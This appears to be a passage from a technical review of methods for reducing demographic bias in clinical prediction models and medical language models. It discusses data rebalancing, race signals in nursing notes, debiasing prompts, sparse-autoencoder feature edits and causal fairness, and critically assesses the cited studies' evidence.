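Agmon and colleagues tried rebalancing the training data for the two tasks they had used for INLP and TeDi-BERT, readmission to intensive care and length of stay. Their training set had 17,264 men and 13,553 women, and they made the numbers equal in three ways:

- **Fewer men.** They dropped 3,711 men at random.
- **SMOTE.** This older technique creates a synthetic patient by blending the data of a real patient with those of similar patients in the same group. They used it to add 3,711 women.
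- **MedGAN.** Here one neural network generates synthetic patients while another tries to tell them from real ones. They used it to add the same number of women.

| Method | Readmission | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer men | Worse for both sexes | Worse for both sexes |
| SMOTE | Better for both sexes | Worse for both sexes |
| MedGAN | Better for both sexes | No significant change |

Dropping men made predictions worse for women too, although the model still had every woman's record. Much of what a model learns about illness from men evidently applies to women, so the harm from discarding 12 percent of the patients outweighed the benefit of balancing the data. Adding synthetic women helped with only one task. Agmon and colleagues suggest that the patients MedGAN generated may have been too noisy to be useful, and they point out that these methods were designed for data far more imbalanced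 than a 56 to 44 split.

None of the three methods hides a patient's sex or forces men and women to have the same outcomes, so the losses do not support the objection about risk factors.

Disparate Impact Remover, which does try to hide the group from the data, had a milder effect in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes* (2026), a study of heart failure patients. The method adjusts the input values so that each has a similar distribution in every group. Before any correction, the model for one type of heart failure missed bad outcomes in Hispanic patients 1.22 times as often as in White patients. The model for the other type missed them in Black patients 0.78 times as often as in White patients. Disparate Impact Remover reduced these differences with a slight loss in AUROC, as did adversarial training and a form of post-processing.

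### Race in notes that do not mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether deleting the words for race is enough to hide a patient's race. They used nursing notes on about 28,000 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,000 from Columbia University's hospital in New York. They removed "Black", "White", "African-American", "Caucasian" and similar words wherever they occurred, which would also have removed "black" from "black stool". From the Columbia notes they also removed neighborhoods and other place names that could indicate race.

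Classifiers could still tell Black from White patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York ones. Deleting the 25 words most indicative of each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUROC only to 0.73.

Clues such as "sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, which is harder to justify because Black patients' skin also bruises and turns pale. Nurses may be overlooking these signs on darker skin. If so, the notes are missing medical information about Black patients that deletion cannot restore.

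Other clues came from how nurses described people. Among married women, 64 percent of White patients' notes mentioned a husband, compared with 50 percent of Black patients' notes. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of White patients. "Difficult" was more common for Black patients in Boston, but part of that difference came from "difficult stick", meaning a patient whose veins are hard to find with a needle. A program that deletes single words cannot distinguish this use from a complaint about the patient.

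Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the redacted notes. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time and said they were purely guessing on about three-quarters of the notes. The team concluded that people could not notice a model relying on race. The survey is weak evidence that models do better than doctors, though, because the team chose four notes that its model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided. The model would also have been right about half the time on those ten notes.

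A simulation showed how a model can learn unequal care from race information hidden in clinical notes. The team took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, gave half of the patients an imaginary condition at random, and assigned treatment more often to the White patients who had it. They then trained a model on the notes with the words for race deleted. When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by 3, and when the rates differed by 30, the recommendations differed by nearly 10. Deleting the words for race therefore blocked at most part of the bias. The model could not have learned the bias from the condition itself, which was equally common in both groups.

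Inferring race from notes can also be useful, because records often omit race and hospitals need it to check whether their care is equal. In 2026, Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues in Toronto compared models that do this. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary from UHN, the hospital network involved, reports that the most accurate and fairest model was a neural network built around the layered structure of a record. It outperformed language models that process the text as one continuous sequence. Training with fairness rules reduced bias in some models and lowered accuracy in others.

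Group size did not fully explain the differences in performance between groups. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay about the study by one of its researchers, attributes them to what clinicians write down about which patients, and how explicitly. If that is right, resampling the groups to equal size would not remove the differences.

### Clinicians' wording

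Differences in wording can distort a prediction even if the model never infers the patient's race. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, gives the example of a BERT model that predicts which psychiatric patients will become violent. From its general training, BERT has learned to associate "violence" with words such as "resist" and "non-compliance", which may be useful warning signs. But earlier research found that doctors use such negative words more often about Black patients. If they do so even when Black patients behave no differently from others, the model will overestimate Black patients' risk of violence.

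The usual advice, to train on data that represent every group, would not help here because adding more Black patients would add more notes with the same slanted wording. Keeling's example is hypothetical and depends on the behavior being the same across groups. If patients who distrust a hospital do refuse treatment more often, "refused" is an accurate description, and the refusal may affect the outcome.

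Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, tested the effect of such wording on predictions of death in MIMIC-III. They used a published list of stigmatizing terms, including "noncompliant", "abuser", "combative" and "drug seeking". Identifying a patient as Black in the model's input lowered the predicted probability of death by 16 percent, while identifying the patient as White had almost no effect. When they removed the stigmatizing terms from the notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

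They then deleted the terms from the training notes. Predictions based on the first 24 hours in intensive care improved, and the gap in F-score between Black and White patients shrank from 2.97 to 0.05 percent. Unlike the deletions by Minot and colleagues, this method removed clinicians' judgments and left the patient's race, sex and diseases in the note.

Even this list contains some medical information. "Narcotics" and "substance abuse" can describe a real danger to the patient, and in intensive care "compliance" can mean how easily the lungs stretch. Liu and colleagues got better results when they deleted the terms only from notes by "central" clinicians, who shared patients with many colleagues and were more likely to use such language. Since deleting fewer of the terms worked better, some of them probably help predict death.

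The problem also depends on the kind of text. Pathologists describe tissue under a microscope and have little reason to comment on the patient. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026), the features that a model used to identify where a cancer had started hardly overlapped with those that predicted race. Removing the overlapping features changed the F-scores for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. The result shows that race and medical content are not always linked in clinical text, although identifying a cancer's site is an easier case than predicting death, because the answer is usually visible in the tissue.

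### Counterfactual copies of clinical notes

Counterfactual augmentation performed best on general text, but few researchers have tested it on clinical notes. It still does well on online biographies. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes the gender in a biography's embedding, converts the result back into text and adds that text to the training data. This narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women more than deleting gendered words did, without making predictions of profession less accurate.

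The closest clinical experiment is *FairEHR-CLP* (Wang, Pillai and colleagues, 2024), which gave each surgical patient in the training data a synthetic counterpart with a different age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance. A 55-year-old White man with diabetes might be paired with a 60-year-old Black woman with diabetes. One network generated matching vital signs and laboratory results. The team removed demographic details from the notes and used the language model Llama 2 to paraphrase what remained. They then trained the prediction model to give both members of a pair similar embeddings while it learned the outcomes from the real patients.

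Wang and colleagues predicted delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission in three databases, including MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Across these nine tests, their model with demographic information had an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.837 for a model without it. They credit the demographic information for the gain and describe the two models as comparably fair. But the model without it had the smaller average gap in true and false positive rates in all nine tests, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from knowing the patient's age or sex.

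Llama 2 only reworded the notes, so this experiment did not test swapping in the notes themselves. To swap the sex in a real note, someone would have to decide what else must change. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency triage, excluded 22 cases from its gender swaps because they involved pregnancy or complaints about organs such as the prostate and ovaries. A developer could also exclude such notes from training, but that would not remove swapped copies that seem plausible and have the wrong outcome.

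*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) avoids this difficulty by changing the writer instead of the patient. It creates versions of a clinical note in the style of other caregivers, so that a model learns to rely less on who wrote it. The patient's illness and outcome don't depend on who writes the note, so each new version can keep the original label.

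## Experiments with prompts and internal edits in large language models

A hospital that uses a large language model usually cannot retrain it or change its training data, but it can add instructions to the prompt, the text the model receives with the patient's record. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also edit its internal values while it processes a note.

### Telling a model to ignore gender

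*EQUITRIAGE* tested such an instruction on five models, which rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 using short case descriptions based on emergency records from MIMIC-IV. Each of the 9,346 cases had a female and a male version, with different first names. The instruction told the models to judge only by signs of clinical severity and not to let demographics influence them. A separate test omitted the instruction and removed the patient's name, age and gender.

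| Model | Pairs rated differently, plain prompt | With the instruction | With name, age and gender removed | Net disadvantage to women, plain prompt (points) | With the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 0.5 | −4.2 |
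| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

The net disadvantage to women is the share of pairs in which the model rated the woman less urgent minus the share in which it rated the man less urgent, calculated here from the published ratios. The instruction worked best in Gemini, where it cut this disadvantage by about two-thirds without lowering agreement with the triage nurses. It barely reduced the disadvantage in DeepSeek, where it was largest. In GPT-4.1 Nano, the instruction replaced a slight disadvantage to women with a much larger one to men, a change too big to be chance with this many pairs.

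The share of pairs rated differently also rose steeply in Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, which *EQUITRIAGE* interprets as greater sensitivity to gender. In the test that removed name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining disagreement must come from randomness in the model's output. Nemotron's ratings differed on 63.5 percent of these pairs. Mistral's differed on 13.5 percent, about as often as when the gender differed. Mistral's disagreements also remained almost evenly split between women and men, so the instruction may have made its answers less stable rather than more sensitive to gender.

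Removing patients' age, gender and name lowered all five models' agreement with the nurses' ratings, by 0.01 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models may have lost useful information, because age matters in triage. But removing gender and name may also have contributed to the drop, and the nurses' ratings may be biased.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tried similar prompts on a simpler task, deciding from a discharge summary whether a patient had each of 16 diseases. An instruction to use only clinical findings corrected 12.9 percent of the errors made by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but made 2.8 percent of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, the result was a net loss of 126 correct answers. A request for objective, neutral judgment led to a net loss of 83.

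### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Another common suggestion is to make the model reason in steps before it answers, in the hope that explicit clinical reasoning will reduce its reliance on stereotypes. The results conflict. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* concluded that step-by-step prompting may reduce differences by race and sex, and found no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

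In *EQUITRIAGE*, the same technique lowered agreement with nurses in every model. Gemini's agreement fell from 0.598 to 0.006 because it put 93 percent of patients at the most urgent level. A drop that large might also come from a fault in how the program extracted an urgency level from the longer answers. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7 percent of errors but made 47.5 percent of correct answers wrong. Their scoring counted any reply outside the permitted options as wrong.

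*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) studied stigmatizing language in notes rather than the patient's gender. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias this language caused, but decisions still got worse as the notes contained more of it. Having each model rewrite the note in neutral terms before deciding worked less well than step-by-step reasoning, apparently because the models were poor at recognizing the stigmatizing words that influenced them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model will find and remove biased wording on request.

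### Debiasing prompts and real differences

Telling a model to ignore a characteristic can also suppress correct answers that depend on that characteristic. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, found that 32 reward treating groups alike, and built a test for this problem. The test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. In one legal question, a shop that bans head coverings at work can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

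Two scores summarize the answers. On the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong group and *C* the number of times it answers that there is no difference. On the other 1,000 questions, let *D* and *E* be the number of times it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Then:

- DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)
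- CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

DiffAware measures how many real differences the model recognizes. CtxtAware falls when the model also sees differences where there are none. Both have a maximum of 1, and guessing scores one-third on each. In this invented example, a debiasing prompt makes a model distinguish between groups half as often:

| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
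| Correct group (*A*) | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong group (*B*) | 100 | 50 |
| "No difference", although there is one (*C*) | 300 | 650 |
| Picks a group although there is no difference (*D* + *E*) | 200 | 100 |
| DiffAware | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CtxtAware | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If a benchmark contained only questions where groups should be treated alike, the prompt would appear to be a clear success, because the number of unjustified distinctions fell from 200 to 100. The results would not include the 300 correct answers lost because of the prompt.

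Wang and colleagues tested four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models from 2024. One prompt asked for an answer free of stereotypes, and another warned that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. It fell much more on questions about values, but it also fell on questions about facts. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer, when given the prompt, that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, perhaps because the prompts made the models more likely to grant asylum to someone.

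The team then wrote three prompts that encouraged the models to recognize differences. These raised DiffAware on the questions about values, but CtxtAware generally fell because the models also began to distinguish between groups they should have treated alike. A single general sentence that encourages or discourages distinctions between groups seems to change how often a model makes them without improving its judgment about when to make them.

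None of the eight parts is clinical, and Wang and colleagues say they left out medical reasons for treating groups differently. The size of the effect therefore cannot be assumed to be the same for hospital notes, but the risk probably exists there too. For example, a model told to disregard sex could ignore women's higher risk of urinary infections.

### Telling a model to consider disparities

Some guidance for clinical AI recommends the opposite kind of instruction, one asking the model to keep diversity, equity and inclusion in mind. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models multiple-choice questions from four medical collections and gathered 376,000 answers. Each question appeared in four forms: alone, with an irrelevant instruction, with a neutral clinical instruction, and with a sentence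 about equity. The neutral instructions were as long as the equity ones, so the comparison separates the effect of the topic from the effect of adding text.

With no added sentence, 0.7 percent of the models' answers mentioned a race, social situation or other demographic detail that was not in the question. The irrelevant instruction left that rate unchanged. The equity sentence raised it to 33.1 percent. The rate rose in all 47 models, and the typical model added such details 18 times as often as with the irrelevant instruction. The rate ranged from 14 to 56 percent across different wordings of the equity sentence.

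Of the additions, 91 percent were general statements about a population, such as which groups have a disease more often, although Mardian and Liu summarize the result as models inventing patient demographics. The instruction asked about disparities, so a model that mentioned them was mostly following the instruction. In a stricter second check, only 0.71 percent of the answers to prompts with the equity sentence attributed an invented detail to the patient.

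In the same check, the added material changed the chosen option in 2.4 percent of answers, almost always to a wrong one. In one case, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in the neck and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis under the other three conditions. With the equity sentence, it considered disease rates in Black and Hispanic women, although the question did not give her race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

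Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8 to 72.0 percent, less than it would have if the sentence about equity had simply made 2.4 percent of answers wrong. Either the sentence also corrected some other answers, or the models would have made some of the errors attributed to it anyway. Language models did the checking in both rounds. The study is good evidence that a sentence about equity changes what models write, but weaker evidence that it harms many patients. Real notes usually state the patient's age and sex, so a model would also have fewer missing details to fill in.

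### Finding a feature for race

Prompts don't directly control a model's internal processing, so some researchers try to edit it. They first need to find where the model represents a characteristic, which is difficult because each of the thousands of numbers in an embedding usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that helps separate these concepts. It learns to convert an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then to rebuild the embedding from that list. Only a few features are above zero at any time, and as a result many respond to one recognizable topic. Researchers can set a feature to zero or raise it, rebuild the embedding and run the rest of the model on the result.

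In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran discharge summaries of Black and White adults from MIMIC-III through the models and trained a simple classifier to predict race from the features. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African-American". Used alone, it predicted which patients were Black with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

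The existing descriptions of the features came from general text and often did not fit medicine. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements, so the team had another language model write new descriptions from clinical notes. The two senses of "white" were a problem here too, because the features for White patients also responded to "white blood cell".

In the hospital notes, the feature for Black patients responded to preterm labor and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black women. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. Some of these links may reflect what the models learned from the internet, and others how often the topics occur together in society, but none of these topics describes a patient's race.

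To test whether the feature affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace raised it slightly while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written explanations never gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed its influence. But the feature also responds to mentions of fights and prison, so raising it may have suggested violence directly. The experiment does not show that adding "Black" to a note would have such a large effect.

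### Switching the feature off

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in a deliberately simple task. They asked the models to invent 500 short case descriptions of patients for each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They then repeated this with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and again with the feature set to zero.

| Condition | Model size | Share of Black patients, original | With the instruction | With the feature off |
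|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The paper treats a lower share of Black patients as better, which is reasonable when a model makes nearly every patient with a condition Black. But fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women, so a share that is too low would also be inaccurate. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) used a more suitable target for invented cases, the actual racial distribution of each disease in the United States.

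In the next tests, the models read real summaries of hospital stays and answered yes or no to whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy or fibroids. The team also tested both models on Q-Pain, whose cases all describe patients who should get pain medication. They made a Black and a White version of each case and compared the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" between the two versions.

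Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model. For cocaine abuse, the log-odds of a "yes" were 0.15 higher for Black patients, which multiplies the odds by about 1.16. The largest difference was 0.51 for fibroids, a factor of about 1.67. On pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients and the larger one favored White patients.

This time the team switched off every feature related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The difference between Black and White patients hardly changed. It shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and stayed the same in the other three tests. Switching off such features in five layers instead of one did not help. The gap between "yes" and "no" changed by less than 3 percent in every task. By itself, that could be a good sign, because removing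 an irrelevant characteristic should leave most of the answer intact.

An instruction not to make assumptions based on the patient's race worked better, significantly reducing the racial difference in four of the five tests. On cocaine abuse it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. A hospital could not know in advance which tasks would be overcorrected, so it would have to test the instruction on each one.

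### Race and clinical concepts

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few features when it generates a short fictional case, but that race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts when it processes a real note. The feature for Black patients also responds to pregnancy complications. If features for high blood pressure or sickle cell disease also carried information about race, a developer would have to choose between leaving that information in place and deleting medical facts. It would also be hard to tell whether an active hypertension feature reflected only the patient's blood pressure or also their race.

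The paper offers this as a possible explanation but does not test it. The two versions of each note had the same medical content, so the racial difference must have come from the added words for race or, in the pain cases, from the names. Switching off the race features did not remove the difference, so information about race must have affected the output in some other way. That information may have changed how the model represented the clinical facts, as the entanglement explanation implies. It may also have bypassed the edited layers or been stored in parts of the embedding that the autoencoder captured poorly. LEACE and INLP have a related problem with correlated information.

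The team wanted to stop models from using race where it was irrelevant, so they chose tasks in which it should not matter. They warned that removing its influence everywhere would impose demographic parity and could hide relevant clinical features. The choice is easy to defend for pain medication, but less clearly so for the other tasks. Ahsan and Wallace wanted the model to look for evidence in the individual patient's history, but the prompt asked whether the patient was "at risk" of the condition. A doctor might reasonably consider a group's higher rate of fibroids when answering that question.

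Race was supposed to be useless in these tasks, so the experiment tests whether switching off features removes bias. On real notes, switching them off mostly failed to do so. The experiment provides little evidence on whether debiasing can also transfer poorly by discarding useful information. The evidence also comes from two small models and one hospital, although the team found a similar feature, with similar links to cocaine and prison, in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

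### Correcting unreliable answers

In 2026, Sakib and colleagues developed a more successful method that does not look for the characteristic, for use in recognizing 16 diseases in discharge summaries. They ran every summary twice, identifying the patient as male in one prompt and female in the other. Changing that word reversed the Llama model's answer in 25.1 percent of cases, and in 53.5 percent for hypertension. The summary stayed the same and contained the evidence for the diagnosis, so when the two answers differed, one had to be wrong. The usual objection to such tests, that sex may legitimately change the risk, is therefore weak here.

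The method converts the model's internal numbers at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no", and compares the gap between them at an early layer with the gap at the last one:

1. If both layers favor the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, the method pushes the final answer further in that direction.
2. If both favor "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes toward "no".
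3. In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

The size of the adjustment is proportional to the early gap. With the team's main settings, if an early gap of 0.8 in favor of "yes" grew to 2.0, the method would add 0.8 to the final gap. If the gap grew only to 1.0, the method would subtract 0.8.

The method corrected 17.7 percent of the model's errors and made 1.3 percent of its correct answers wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers. The share of answers that changed with the stated gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent overall, from 53.5 to 38.0 percent for hypertension and from 35.1 to 21.5 percent for diabetes. It rose by about 3.5 percentage points for a type of high blood fat and for poor circulation in the leg veins. The method was four times as likely to correct an error that depended on the stated gender as one that appeared for both genders. It also produced net gains with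 models from two other developers and on three other sets of medical text.

The method improved the results, but more than a fifth of the answers still depended on a word that should not have mattered. All the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and the text already documented the diseases. When a model instead predicts at admission whether a patient will die, a preference that depends on the patient's age may be correct. The method has no information about which characteristics are risk factors, so it could weaken a justified influence as easily as an unjustified one.

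Other approaches change what a model learns or reads. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* mentions a team that evaluated eight models on clinical questions and then proposed reducing the biases it found through preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Xing and Gouliev had a model retrieve outside information before ranking possible diagnoses, and concluded that this may reduce some explicit racial bias. Retrieval could in principle supply the medical evidence for using or ignoring a patient characteristic in a particular case, which a general instruction cannot do.

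## Using medical judgment to decide which patterns to keep

An instruction to ignore a patient's sex applies to both the pain of a broken bone and the risk of a urinary infection, although sex is medically relevant only to the infection. Van Aken and colleagues wanted to remove harmful patterns while keeping plausible risk factors. They proposed training a model in rounds, with medical professionals defining which of its patterns were favorable and which were adverse. They described this feedback loop in one sentence and did not specify how many clinicians would take part, what evidence they would need or what would happen when they disagreed.

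### A table of patterns

A hospital could run such a loop with a table that has one row for each pair of characteristic and outcome. Clinicians would first write down the direction and rough size of the difference they expect, along with their evidence. They should do this before seeing any predictions, because it is easy to think of a medical reason for a result after seeing it. Developers would then change the characteristic in real notes and record how the model's predictions change. Finally, the clinicians would mark the pattern "keep", "remove" or "unresolved".

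These four rows use the behavior of the three models that van Aken and colleagues tested. The expectations and marks are illustrations.

| Pattern | Expected difference | Evidence | Models' behavior | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older age and death | Higher risk; in the general population, it doubles about every eight years | Strong | CORe's predicted risk rises with age; BioBERT's is flat until "over 90" | Keep |
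| Male sex and urinary infection | Lower risk, about half of women's in MIMIC-III | Strong (anatomy) | BioBERT lowers the probability for men | Keep |
| "African American" and fewer diagnoses | No general decrease | No known cause would make many unrelated diseases rarer at once | CORe and, less strongly, BioBERT lower many diagnoses | Remove |
| "Transgender" and lower risk of death | Unknown | Seven training notes, probably mostly about young patients | All three models lower the risk slightly | Unresolved |

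Some models handle a pattern poorly even when it is marked "keep". BioBERT fails on age because it barely uses age information, so its developers would have to strengthen the pattern, which no debiasing method is designed to do.

The size for urinary infections comes from comparing women's share of infected patients with their share of all patients in MIMIC-III. This gap narrows in old age, so the table should have a separate row for each age group. The "remove" mark covers only the general drop in diagnoses, so a higher probability of high blood pressure for African American patients would need its own row.

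Seven notes are too few to show whether transgender patients have a different risk from other patients with the same note. Clinicians might want to mark the transgender pattern "remove" because the evidence is so thin, but removing it would assume that the risk is the same. The hospital still needs a default, and a cautious one would be to stop the word from lowering the predicted risk and to warn doctors that the model was trained on almost no such patients.

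The expected size of an effect is harder to specify than its direction. Medical research usually reports the total difference between two groups, whereas a counterfactual test measures the effect of changing a word in an otherwise unchanged note. If a note already describes failing kidneys and frailty, changing the age from 40 to 72 should raise the predicted risk by much less than population statistics suggest.

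The table would also be long. Pairing each of three genders and four ethnicities with death and each of 1,266 diagnosis codes gives 8,869 rows, without counting age. Van Aken and colleagues plotted only the 24 most common diagnoses. Restricting the table to those and death would leave 175 rows, but then nobody would review harmful patterns in rarer diseases.

After marking the patterns, developers still need to change the model. During fine-tuning, they could penalize it whenever its predictions differ between two versions of a note, but only for the outcomes marked "remove".

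### Separating the paths from characteristic to outcome

Path-specific causal fairness divides the difference between two groups according to how it arises, so that clinicians can object to one cause and accept another. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, apply it to health records. They sort the variables into four sets:

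- **The characteristic**, such as sex or race.
- **The outcome**, such as a heart attack.
- **Mediators**, which the characteristic may influence and which influence the outcome in turn. Here they are the diagnoses, drugs and test results in the patient's record.
- **Confounders**, which are associated with both the characteristic and the outcome but are not results of the characteristic. Here they include other demographic details, earlier illnesses and how often the person sees a doctor.

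Suppose a model flags 10 percent of women as likely to have a heart attack. It would flag 15 percent if their recorded sex changed to male and everything else stayed the same. It would flag 22 percent if their records also changed to what they would have been for men. Then:

- direct effect = 15 − 10 = 5 points
- indirect effect = 15 − 22 = −7 points

The indirect effect is the rate with women's records minus the rate with men's, so a negative value means men's records raise the rate. A third quantity, the spurious effect, measures differences that come from the confounders.

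Clinicians can then decide which effects to allow. For pain after a fracture, they would probably reject a direct effect of race. For urinary infections, they should accept a direct effect of sex, because sex affects risk through the length of the urethra, which clinicians rarely record. Kashyap and colleagues treat direct effects as a sign of discrimination, which would be wrong for urinary infections.

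The researchers tested the approach on the effects of sex in predicting heart attack and lupus (an immune disease), and the effects of race in predicting type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia. The data were coded hospital records and insurance claims, without notes. For each disease, they used earlier research on disparities to choose which effects to reduce. For example, doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, so they targeted the direct effect of race.

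The loss of accuracy depended on which path was targeted. For schizophrenia, the team selected features that predicted the disease well but differed little between Black and White patients. This eliminated the direct effect and lowered the AUROC only from 0.759 to 0.758. For heart attacks, a resampling method also eliminated the direct effect with little loss of accuracy (an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.812). But reducing the indirect effect from 0.153 to 0.027 lowered the AUROC to 0.695. This fits the argument about risk factors, since the indirect path runs through the patient's medical history. For diabetes, eliminating both effects gave an AUROC of 0.689, while the most accurate model reached 0.743. No method was best for every disease, and simple feature selection sometimes did better than methods designed for causal fairness.

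Kashyap and colleagues also concluded that ordinary training adds bias. The direct effect of being Black was 1.8 percentage points in the schizophrenia records and 12.0 in the model's predictions. These figures are hard to compare because the team converted risks into yes-or-no predictions, using a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. For a rare disease, such a threshold flags far more people than will get a diagnosis. If 1 percent of White and 1.2 percent of Black patients had the disease, and the model flagged 30 and 36 percent, the gap would be 0.2 points in the records and 6 points in the predictions, even though the ratio between the groups would be 1.2 in both.

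The effect estimates are also uncertain. A model that never receives a patient's sex cannot use it directly, so the direct effect of sex should be zero. Yet the lupus model trained without sex or race had a measured direct effect of −0.089, compared with −0.038 for the model that received both. This is probably because the team estimated effects from a reduced set of features, so some influence through the rest of the record was counted as direct. In simulations with 750 features and 100,000 patients, the estimates were off by an average of 11 percent for the direct effect and 18 percent for the indirect effect. With 10,000 patients, the errors were 46 and 78 percent.

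Even the direction of an effect can be confusing. By the paper's own formula, the positive indirect effect for heart attacks means that women's records raise the predicted rate, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the model favors a typically male set of symptoms.

The results also depend on a causal graph that the data cannot confirm. Kashyap and colleagues treat the number of doctor visits as a confounder. If discrimination or poverty makes it harder for Black patients to see a doctor, the number of visits is partly a result of race and should be treated as a mediator, which would change the estimated effects. The graph groups the whole medical record into one set, so it combines real differences in illness and missed diagnoses on the same path.

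Lupus poses the same problem as heart disease in women. Kashyap and colleagues set out to reduce the direct effect of sex because an experiment had found that clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with identical symptoms. But lupus is much more common in women, so part of the effect is probably a real difference in risk. They acknowledge that clinical experts would still have to help choose the final model.

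### Testing whether a characteristic helps every group

Training a second model can provide some of the evidence for the table. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compares a model that receives patients' group characteristics with one that does not. It sets two conditions for using the characteristics. Every group's predictions must be at least as accurate with them as without them, and no group may get more accurate predictions by reporting another group's characteristics.

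A small example from the paper shows how a model can improve overall and still fail:

| Group | Patients | Had the outcome | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

The model adds a fixed amount to the score for being young and another for being a woman. Each amount alone must be enough to flag a patient, because the model has to flag young men and older women. Young women get both amounts, so the model flags them even though none has the outcome. They would get correct predictions if they reported being older men. A more flexible model could learn a separate pattern for young women, but only with enough of them in the data.

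Suriyakumar and colleagues applied the test to six clinical datasets. When they added age, sex or HIV status to a simple model in the usual way, they found a significant violation in error rates on four of them. They then used coded data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points and the rate for White men by 8.1 points, but raised the rate for Black men by 2.7 points and for men in the "other" category by 1.9.

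The paper calls both increases statistically significant, but the evidence is weak. The test set had only about 413 patients, divided among six groups, and the range of gains in the text does not match the table. The formula for the significance test also has its inequality signs reversed, so it is unclear which violations the test detected.

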